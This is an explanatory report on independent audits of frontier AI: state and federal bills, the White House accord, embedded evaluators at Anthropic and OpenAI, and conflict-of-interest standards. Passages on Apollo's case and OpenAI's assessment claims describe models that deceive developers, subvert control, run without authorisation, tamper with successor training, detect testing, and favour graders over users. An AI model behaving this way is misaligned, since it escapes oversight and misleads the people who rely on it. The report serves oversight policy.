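A competent auditor would have a good chance of finding this, because the original score sheet does not match the committee's memo and the framework does not allow anyone to reclassify answers after the test. The auditor would report a departure from the framework and a weak control, because one manager could change a result without telling the committee. California's rules would have kept the people who designed the test off the audit team. If Larkfield refused to hand over the manager's messages, the auditor would have to record that too.

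Larkfield would then have to publish the report within 30 days, but it might black out the number of dangerous answers on grounds of public safety. Illinois officials would learn that Larkfield broke its rule but might not learn by how much. The Attorney General could still sue and could probably get the full report that way.

The two laws also conflict over the auditor's files. California requires a registered auditor to keep the documents that support its conclusions for at least ten years, while Illinois lets Larkfield forbid the auditor from keeping anything. A locked archive that the auditor controls on Larkfield's premises might satisfy both laws. It would also let someone check the audit later, which the Illinois law does little to ensure.

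The audit could easily miss more serious problems. Neither law sets a maximum number of dangerous answers, so if Larkfield's framework had allowed 50 instead of five, Heron 2 would have complied without anyone changing a score. Larkfield might also have a riskier model that it uses only internally and has never mentioned. Illinois requires it to manage and report the risks of such models, but an auditor who doesn't know that a model exists can't ask for its test results. Neither law gives the auditor a right to inspect the data centres, where unexplained computing time might reveal such a model.

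Fairness falls almost entirely outside the Illinois audit. Suppose a bank uses Heron 2 to summarise loan applications, and the summaries are less favourable when applicants have names common in one ethnic group. Thousands of people might pay more for loans or fail to get them, but no single incident would kill or injure anyone or destroy property. Illinois' auditor would have no duty to check for this bias. AB 1405's standards would apply if the bank or Larkfield commissioned an audit of its controls for complying with California's discrimination laws, but it doesn't require such an audit. Of the four domains in a broad audit, the Illinois mandate covers safety, security and governance, but only as far as they bear on catastrophic risk.

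### Frontier laws without an audit

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in 2026. It uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as Illinois's law and requires a similar public framework, but no audit. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). A company that barely uses third parties could probably comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act has no audit mandate either, and Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, found only minor, though meaningful, differences between that law and SB 53.

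SB 53 still contained a section on independent audits when Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined it in August 2025, but the final law has no audit requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, argues that without robust outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The criticism is persuasive because the state mostly learns about a company's conduct from documents that the company wrote.

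*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), takes a more favourable view. It explains that policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 tries to avoid both mistakes by producing evidence. It trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step" but says it should not be the last, and that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

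That is a sensible defence of starting with disclosure, but it also shows why an audit would be a natural next step. Public bodies can verify a company's account only if someone has seen the records behind it, and SB 53 does not require an outsider to look at them. But people with no ties to the companies may be hard to find. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI.

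Events in 2026 increased the pressure for stronger rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, says it is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the state. Illinois' definition of a critical safety incident might not cover the attack either. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

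In November a group of state officials and outside experts recommended that California require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards. State standards would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that a company with an undemanding framework can pass. Newsom had also ordered officials to speed up work on AB 1405 and SB 813, so the register might open before its 2029 deadline.

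Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, welcomed the recommendations and said companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage leads, urged Newsom to act on them without waiting for his successor. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, as Newsweek reported in *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, cautioned that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls, including conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a technology with so many uses.

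On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, which would go further than the Illinois mandate. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, so Larkfield could not pick a lenient one. The bill would also define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, which would cover the well-funded start-up that the Illinois mandate misses. Its future depends partly on a draft federal bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Illinois allows a company to follow a federal law instead of the state's rules, but only if that law requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

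## The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Congress hasn't passed a federal audit law, so Larkfield can't yet follow one instead of the Illinois law. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) and promised, among other things, to have outsiders assess their safety controls. Several bills would make outside assessment compulsory, but their sponsors disagree about whether private firms or government staff should do it.

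### What the six companies promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers of protection: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to Desai, outside "auditors or evaluators" assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the findings and the response.

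Companies can choose between auditors and evaluators, so Larkfield could hire an evaluator to put the 500 pathogen questions to Heron without having anyone check whether the company's release committee had followed its own rule. Enron's audit committee had a similar job to the board committee's, and its members said they never heard about the auditors' doubts.

The accord is voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

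The accord gave no dates, but on December 3 the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to this timetable:

- By December 31, 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

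That left 19 working days to hire an auditor. The EU's code of practice suggests keeping a public call open for 20 working days just to find an evaluator. The deadline is achievable because the companies had known since September that they would need an auditor, but it favours firms they already work with.

The order of the deadlines is also odd, because companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. If a company asked its new auditor to help write the standards, the auditor would later be judging its own work. There is also no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire a firm on December 31, receive the report in 2029 and still meet every published deadline.

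Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and face independent quality review. Her own firm would probably gain from such rules, but she is right about the gap. Under the accord, an evaluator could help design Heron's safeguards, agree to examine only the least worrying of them, and report that they work.

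The accord does have one advantage over every bill in Congress, which is that the companies are due to act on it this winter.

### The federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft followed months of negotiation. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support it. In July they introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

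Two more proposals appeared in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that these two proposals and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October.

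| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who assesses the company | Who approves the assessor | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | June discussion draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act | A private verifier that the company hires | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | More audits or a lawsuit, but no clear power to stop a release |
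| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | A private verifier | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | A private verifier | A new regulator in the Commerce Department runs the system | The model does not get the approval it needs for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the company | Nobody needs to, because they work for the government | The Commerce Secretary can block the release |
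| Anthropic's draft | Circulated to lawmakers | A private evaluator | Nobody, because evaluators certify themselves | The Commerce Department can ask a federal court to block the model |

The June draft details what a verifier could see. Larkfield would have to provide unredacted records, access to its systems and interviews with staff, as far as the work reasonably required. The company could impose narrow security rules, but the verifier would have to report any material limit on access. Illinois leaves most of this unclear.

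The report would go to the Center, which could ask for the evidence behind it, and to any state attorney general who opted in. The public would see only periodic summaries of findings across companies, since the draft exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. Illinois, by contrast, publishes a redacted report but gives its officials no right to demand the full one.

The June draft also addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audit. If Larkfield's policy allowed 50 dangerous answers instead of five, a verifier would have to decide whether 50 was acceptable, as well as whether Larkfield had stayed within that limit.

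That decision depends on whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Heron 2 is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits and a disaster would cost $500 billion. The benefits equal the expected loss when the chance of disaster is 1% (5/500). A verifier who estimates the chance at 0.2% expects a loss of $1 billion and passes the model, while one who estimates it at 3% expects a loss of $15 billion and fails it. Nobody can measure such a probability closely enough to show which verifier is wrong, and Larkfield would choose its own verifier. The test also lets profits and convenience for Larkfield's customers offset a danger to people who never use Heron.

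If Heron 2 failed its audit, the result might not change much. The June draft allows fines of up to $1 million a day if a company refuses an audit, withholds access or misleads the Center. But after a bad report, Larkfield would mainly have to say what it planned to do and then describe the corrective actions it had taken, "if any". The Center could write stricter rules later, though the draft gives it no clear power to stop a release.

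The July version of the FRONTIER Act added that power. According to BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But only "very large" developers would need ongoing assessment by licensed verifiers. PolicyRisk gives the thresholds as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. If Larkfield had built Heron for $8 billion, it would not need a verifier, even if Heron were the most capable model in the world. The June draft would have covered any company that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

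### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its audit requirement. This was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

OpenAI had already published a blueprint for federal law that included third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint presents its duties as a list, although they have to be carried out in order, because the audits and evaluations depend on methods that do not exist yet. This is a good reason to fund the methods now but a weak reason to delay audits, since auditors can already check some claims without those methods.

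Anthropic's draft would also require outside evaluators, but it sets no standards for them and gives the Commerce Department no power to set any. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Gujarat's auditors competed in much the same way before the experiment. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so only Congress could strengthen the requirements later.

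Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle models that escape containment or automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

### Private auditors or government inspectors

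Supporters of private verifiers argue mainly that verifiers can learn faster than a government. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, a member of the Carnegie Endowment's technology team endorses the FRONTIER Act and expects outside evaluation to build capacity quickly and show what companies do with models they use internally. Another supporter argues in the same statement that verifiers can adapt in ways fixed rules can't. Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, hopes for a competitive market of verifiers, in which firms would presumably try to develop better methods than their competitors.

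Government evaluators who worked inside Larkfield every day would also learn quickly, and might notice a change that a visiting auditor missed. The June draft could have helped the Center attract experts by letting it hire outside normal civil-service rules and pay staff as much as the vice president earns. But private and public assessors would be recruiting from the same few hundred specialists, so there would be a shortage under either system.

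Neither of them makes the tests more accurate, either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. It also warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build, that people may use a model in ways nobody predicted, and that experts agree little about which risks matter most. A government inspector with a poor test of biological risk would be as wrong as a private one, and the government's mistake might be worse because it could become the standard for every company at once.

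Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. A note written the day Larkfield's manager cut the number of dangerous answers from seven to four would have shown an auditor the reason. An explanation written after the auditor asked would be much weaker evidence. The June draft would have required Larkfield to keep the audit report and its supporting material for five years, but not to log such decisions as they were made.

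Audit firms would earn fees from any mandate, so their calls for tougher ones deserve some caution. This demand is still sound, and it would help government inspectors just as much. Evaluators already on site could also observe some decisions directly.

#### Pressure on the assessor

Private verifiers have an incentive to please their clients, and licensing counters it only if someone is willing to revoke licences. The June draft would have required the Center to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, which would have given verifiers a strong reason to be careful. But the draft would also have protected licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could have sued only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and only with clear and convincing evidence of that misconduct. This comes close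 to the blanket immunity that Brundage and colleagues warned against.

The draft also let the Center order an extra audit to reproduce an earlier result. This resembles Gujarat's repeat readings, except that the company would "obtain" the extra audit too. A repeat check is worth much more if the company cannot choose who does it.

Government inspectors have no client, but they answer to political superiors. FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, and the SEC has cut the budget of the board that inspects auditors. Anthropic has a different fear, that an administration able to block models might use the power against a company it dislikes. Hashim describes Anthropic's draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted.

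A hearing before a judge is a reasonable protection against that. But under Anthropic's draft, the court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The hearing would also do nothing to stop an administration from going easy on a company it liked. Publishing the reasons for approving a model would help more with that.

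#### Secrets and money

Inspectors would learn things about Heron that could help a weapons programme, and things Larkfield's rivals would pay to know. Government evaluators can hold security clearances and don't sell their services to competitors, but a government might use what it learns for other purposes. To reassure companies that shared information with the Center for its general work, the June draft barred any government from using that information to regulate them. Companies would want that promise before volunteering information, but it would make a safety inspector's job nearly impossible.

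Neither system is clearly cheaper. If ten developers each had two audits a year at the second of the four proposed assurance levels, and each audit cost about $1 million, the total would be roughly $20 million a year. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center and let it collect fees from large developers, though the Center would have many other duties. The companies could pay for the work whether private firms or officials did it. If the Center collected the money as a levy and chose the verifiers itself, the verifiers would not depend on Larkfield for their fees.

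#### Stopping a release

A private auditor can refuse to sign a report, but only the government or a court can order Larkfield to keep Heron 2 off the market. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts therefore combine private assessment with a government decision. This division makes sense if the officials have enough staff of their own to tell when a verifier is wrong. Otherwise, they would be relying on the judgment of a firm that may want more work from Larkfield.

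SAFE gives the government the widest powers. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before public release, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. The Center could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem.

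The bills differ most when the evidence is unclear. If a verifier thought Heron 2 was probably safe but could not rule out a serious biological risk, MONITOR would keep the model off the market until the government approved it. Under the July version of FRONTIER, Larkfield could release it unless the government found an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would leave it on sale unless officials could persuade a judge otherwise. Requiring approval could delay useful models for months if the regulator were slow, but it would give Larkfield a strong reason to hand over its evidence early. If release is the default, Larkfield benefits the longer the assessor waits for documents.

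## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

None of the bills in Congress has become law, so the outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation. They can see unreleased models, training records and internal test results that earlier testers rarely saw. But the companies chose them, limit what most of them can see, and can remove confidential material from what the evaluators publish.

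### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Outside evaluators used to mostly test a model's final version, shortly before its release. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it still worked through a remote connection. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

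Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught what led to the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company's engineers may use a model for months before its public release. If the model pursues goals its developers did not intend, it could run without authorisation inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor.

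Apollo also points out that much of the risk depends on the company as well as the model, citing METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. An evaluator cannot find out by questioning Heron whether Larkfield monitors every internal use of it, or what managers do when the monitors flag something.

Some models can tell when they are being tested, so Apollo Research wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. This is a good reason to give evaluators that access, but a company could provide it remotely. The case for working on site depends more on the need to question staff and read records.

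Evaluators working inside a company could also ease the conflict between secrecy and public trust. Apollo Research suggests that an outsider could review sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, though it would then matter a great deal who decides what to leave out. Evaluators could also build expertise by working with several developers, provided that outside assessment became normal rather than a favour from one cooperative company.

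### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace the development of frontier AI. Embedded evaluators were to be the first step. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators, and the company was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

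The METR team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

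These terms are much better than those for METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's model. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The laptops create some operational dependence, because a company that controls the equipment could see which files the evaluators open. Anthropic may need that control to protect its secrets, but an evaluator investigating possible misconduct would need a way to work without the company watching.

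Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access but not its authority, because a bank cannot ask its regulator to leave, and no law required Anthropic to make its agreement with METR.

An early test of such access came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, it could redact anything not already public, which is far broader than the categories described in October.

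Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. But according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions matter more, because readers can't tell whether another expert would have interpreted the evidence differently. METR did what it could by publishing a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss.

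Nobody can repeat METR's assessment from the published version, whereas Gujarat's checkers could measure the same smoke again. One remedy would be to let a second team examine the same material under the same confidentiality rules. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

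### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly promised employee-like access on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI said each would receive access "based on what each evaluation needs". This could include versions of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with researchers.

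| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour and some staff | Two public reports, after any redactions |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, to help monitor and correct training | The internals of models, using Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
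| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | Publication after any redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | A public report on released models, and a full report to a board committee |

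METR can set its own priorities within the run it is examining. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. That equals two years of work by one person, which is substantial for an outside evaluation but not much for a company that trains several models.

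Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. The nonprofit's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

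Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This weakens one of the main reasons for working inside a company. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an unreleased model, the public would learn nothing about that model from the report.

The Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full version. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about access or redactions. This is an improvement on Enron, where the auditors' doubts never reached the board. However, the committee oversees OpenAI and does not represent the public, so this channel works only if its members are willing to act on an unwelcome report.

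#### Talking to employees

Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

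Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose a Larkfield engineer knew that a manager had cut Heron 2's count of dangerous answers from seven to four. Under these terms, an engineer who was not on the approved list could not tell an evaluator without Larkfield learning of the contact. The evaluator could then publish the story only if Larkfield confirmed it or the original score sheet turned up. It is reasonable to require corroboration, because employees can be mistaken and an auditor would want a document too. But making the evaluator tell Larkfield about the conversation beforehand is much harder to defend, since it would discourage the people with the most to report.

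OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of partners and the questions they will investigate, especially as nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But Mowshowitz says the terms don't meet Altman's September promise. Transluce also says its own pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

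### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the full scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

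OpenAI's announcement supports Apollo on the main point. It listed four claims that Apollo would assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Records from one part of one model's training could help with the first claim but could not establish the third, which concerns what models did after engineers began using them. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access offered was too limited to assess the claims and was less than OpenAI had announced.

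Chen's word "initial" may explain some of the disagreement. The announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages and promised "selected" models and records, without saying how many OpenAI would select. OpenAI might have planned to start with limited access and expand it later, while Apollo expected broader access from the start. But with only four months for the work, late access may be of little use.

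Even a perfect evaluator can miss a serious fault if it has access to only part of a company's work. Suppose Larkfield trains three models in four stages each, and one of the 12 stages introduced a serious fault. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of them, an evaluator who sees only one stage has a 92% chance (11/12) of missing it. A report of no faults in that stage would be accurate but would provide almost no reassurance about the company.

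EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) likewise reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from answering the questions it came to investigate. The talks were continuing in early December, so OpenAI could still widen access.

OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, saying the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and points to outside groups such as Apollo as the alternative. Apollo has expertise, but in the dispute over access it could only complain. A law giving Apollo a right to the records would address this problem without making the government do the technical work.

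### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators also have their own standard, AEF-1, from the 12-member AI Evaluator Forum. Its full title describes it as a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation, but in practice it is largely a checklist that evaluators publish with their results. Transluce plans to use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the standard's rules on conflicts of interest and argues that it is full of loopholes despite running to about 19 pages. The table lists the standard's main conditions alongside the gaps that remain.

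| Subject | What AEF-1 asks for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and fees do not depend on results | Control by a rival developer, or donors with stakes in AI companies |
| Employment | A statement of whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |
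| Ownership | Disclosure of a competitor's shares in the evaluator, among other interests | Shares that an evaluator has given to a sibling |
| Access | Evaluators choose their own methods | An evaluator's hope that the company will invite it back |
| Publication | Evaluators disclose conflicts of interest | Disclosure warns readers about a conflict but does not remove it |

#### Jobs

The checklist's employment question is the easiest to criticise, because it asks only about work that overlaps with the evaluation. One member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the November assessment, and METR correctly answered "No". METR went beyond the question and disclosed the talks to readers, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. But disclosure doesn't remove a person's interest in pleasing a company they hope to join.

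Bak-Coleman gives two other examples. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the May risk report, which evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to its published safety account of GPT-4o, then later helped write a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past too. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months. California's new standards for registered auditors are also stricter about recent jobs and discussions about future ones. AEF-1 could easily adopt similar rules. An evaluator who began talking to Anthropic about a job could leave the project or do only narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

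These examples show conflicts of interest, but none shows that a conflict changed a finding. The shortage of experts is a good reason to limit cooling-off periods, but not to leave recent jobs off the form.

#### Rivals and relatives

AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar one of the developer's competitors from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is working inside OpenAI and took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the shares. If it does still hold them, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake.

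A client's money usually makes an evaluator too lenient, but investment from the client's rival could make it too harsh. Such an investment could also worry OpenAI, which has to show Goodfire how its models work. American heart specialists have a useful rule for a similar conflict when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

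The sibling example in the table comes from an invented story in which a founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves their AI company and starts a firm that evaluates it. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch this. A general duty to disclose potential conflicts might cover it, but the evaluator would have to decide whether his sister's stake counted as one.

### Shared funders and future access

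Bak-Coleman objects more broadly that evaluators and developers belong to the same small network. An earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces money and careers among the Forum's members. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Those charities fund groups that evaluate the companies, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

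Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for environmental inspections. He expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs. He replies that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, because the public needs to see the evaluators as independent. He also quotes METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

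That is a fair test, and the accountants' code judges independence in appearance in much the same way. But a shared funder is usually a weaker threat to independence than a direct client. A donor might prefer a favourable report because it owns shares in Anthropic, or an alarming one because it worries about catastrophic risk. To judge the threat, readers would need to know how much of an evaluator's income comes from each donor and what that donor owns. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 does not require disclosure of donors' stakes.

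The evaluators' record is some evidence that the companies have not captured them. According to NPR, METR's November report on Anthropic raised concern about AI that improves itself and prompted calls for new regulation. Apollo's earlier joint research with OpenAI found that as training progressed, models could increasingly favour what their graders preferred over users' instructions. Neither example is conclusive. A finding that AI is speeding up a company's research can impress investors as well as alarm legislators, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its report.

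Apollo's joint research with OpenAI also creates a possible self-review problem. The two organisations tested training methods designed to stop models from scheming, and Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. This is less serious than Andersen's work on Enron's partnerships, because testing a method is different from designing it. Apollo should still say which of its current questions overlap with the earlier research, and assign those questions to people who did not work on it.

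Some evaluators and company staff also have personal ties. One researcher OpenAI dismissed was a founding member of Apollo, and another had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety work depends on close, trusting collaboration with outside experts. An accountant would call the same closeness a familiarity threat. An engineer is more likely to confide in someone they trust, but an evaluator may find it harder to criticise a friend's work. A mixed team could keep the benefit of that trust if its final reviewer had no such ties.

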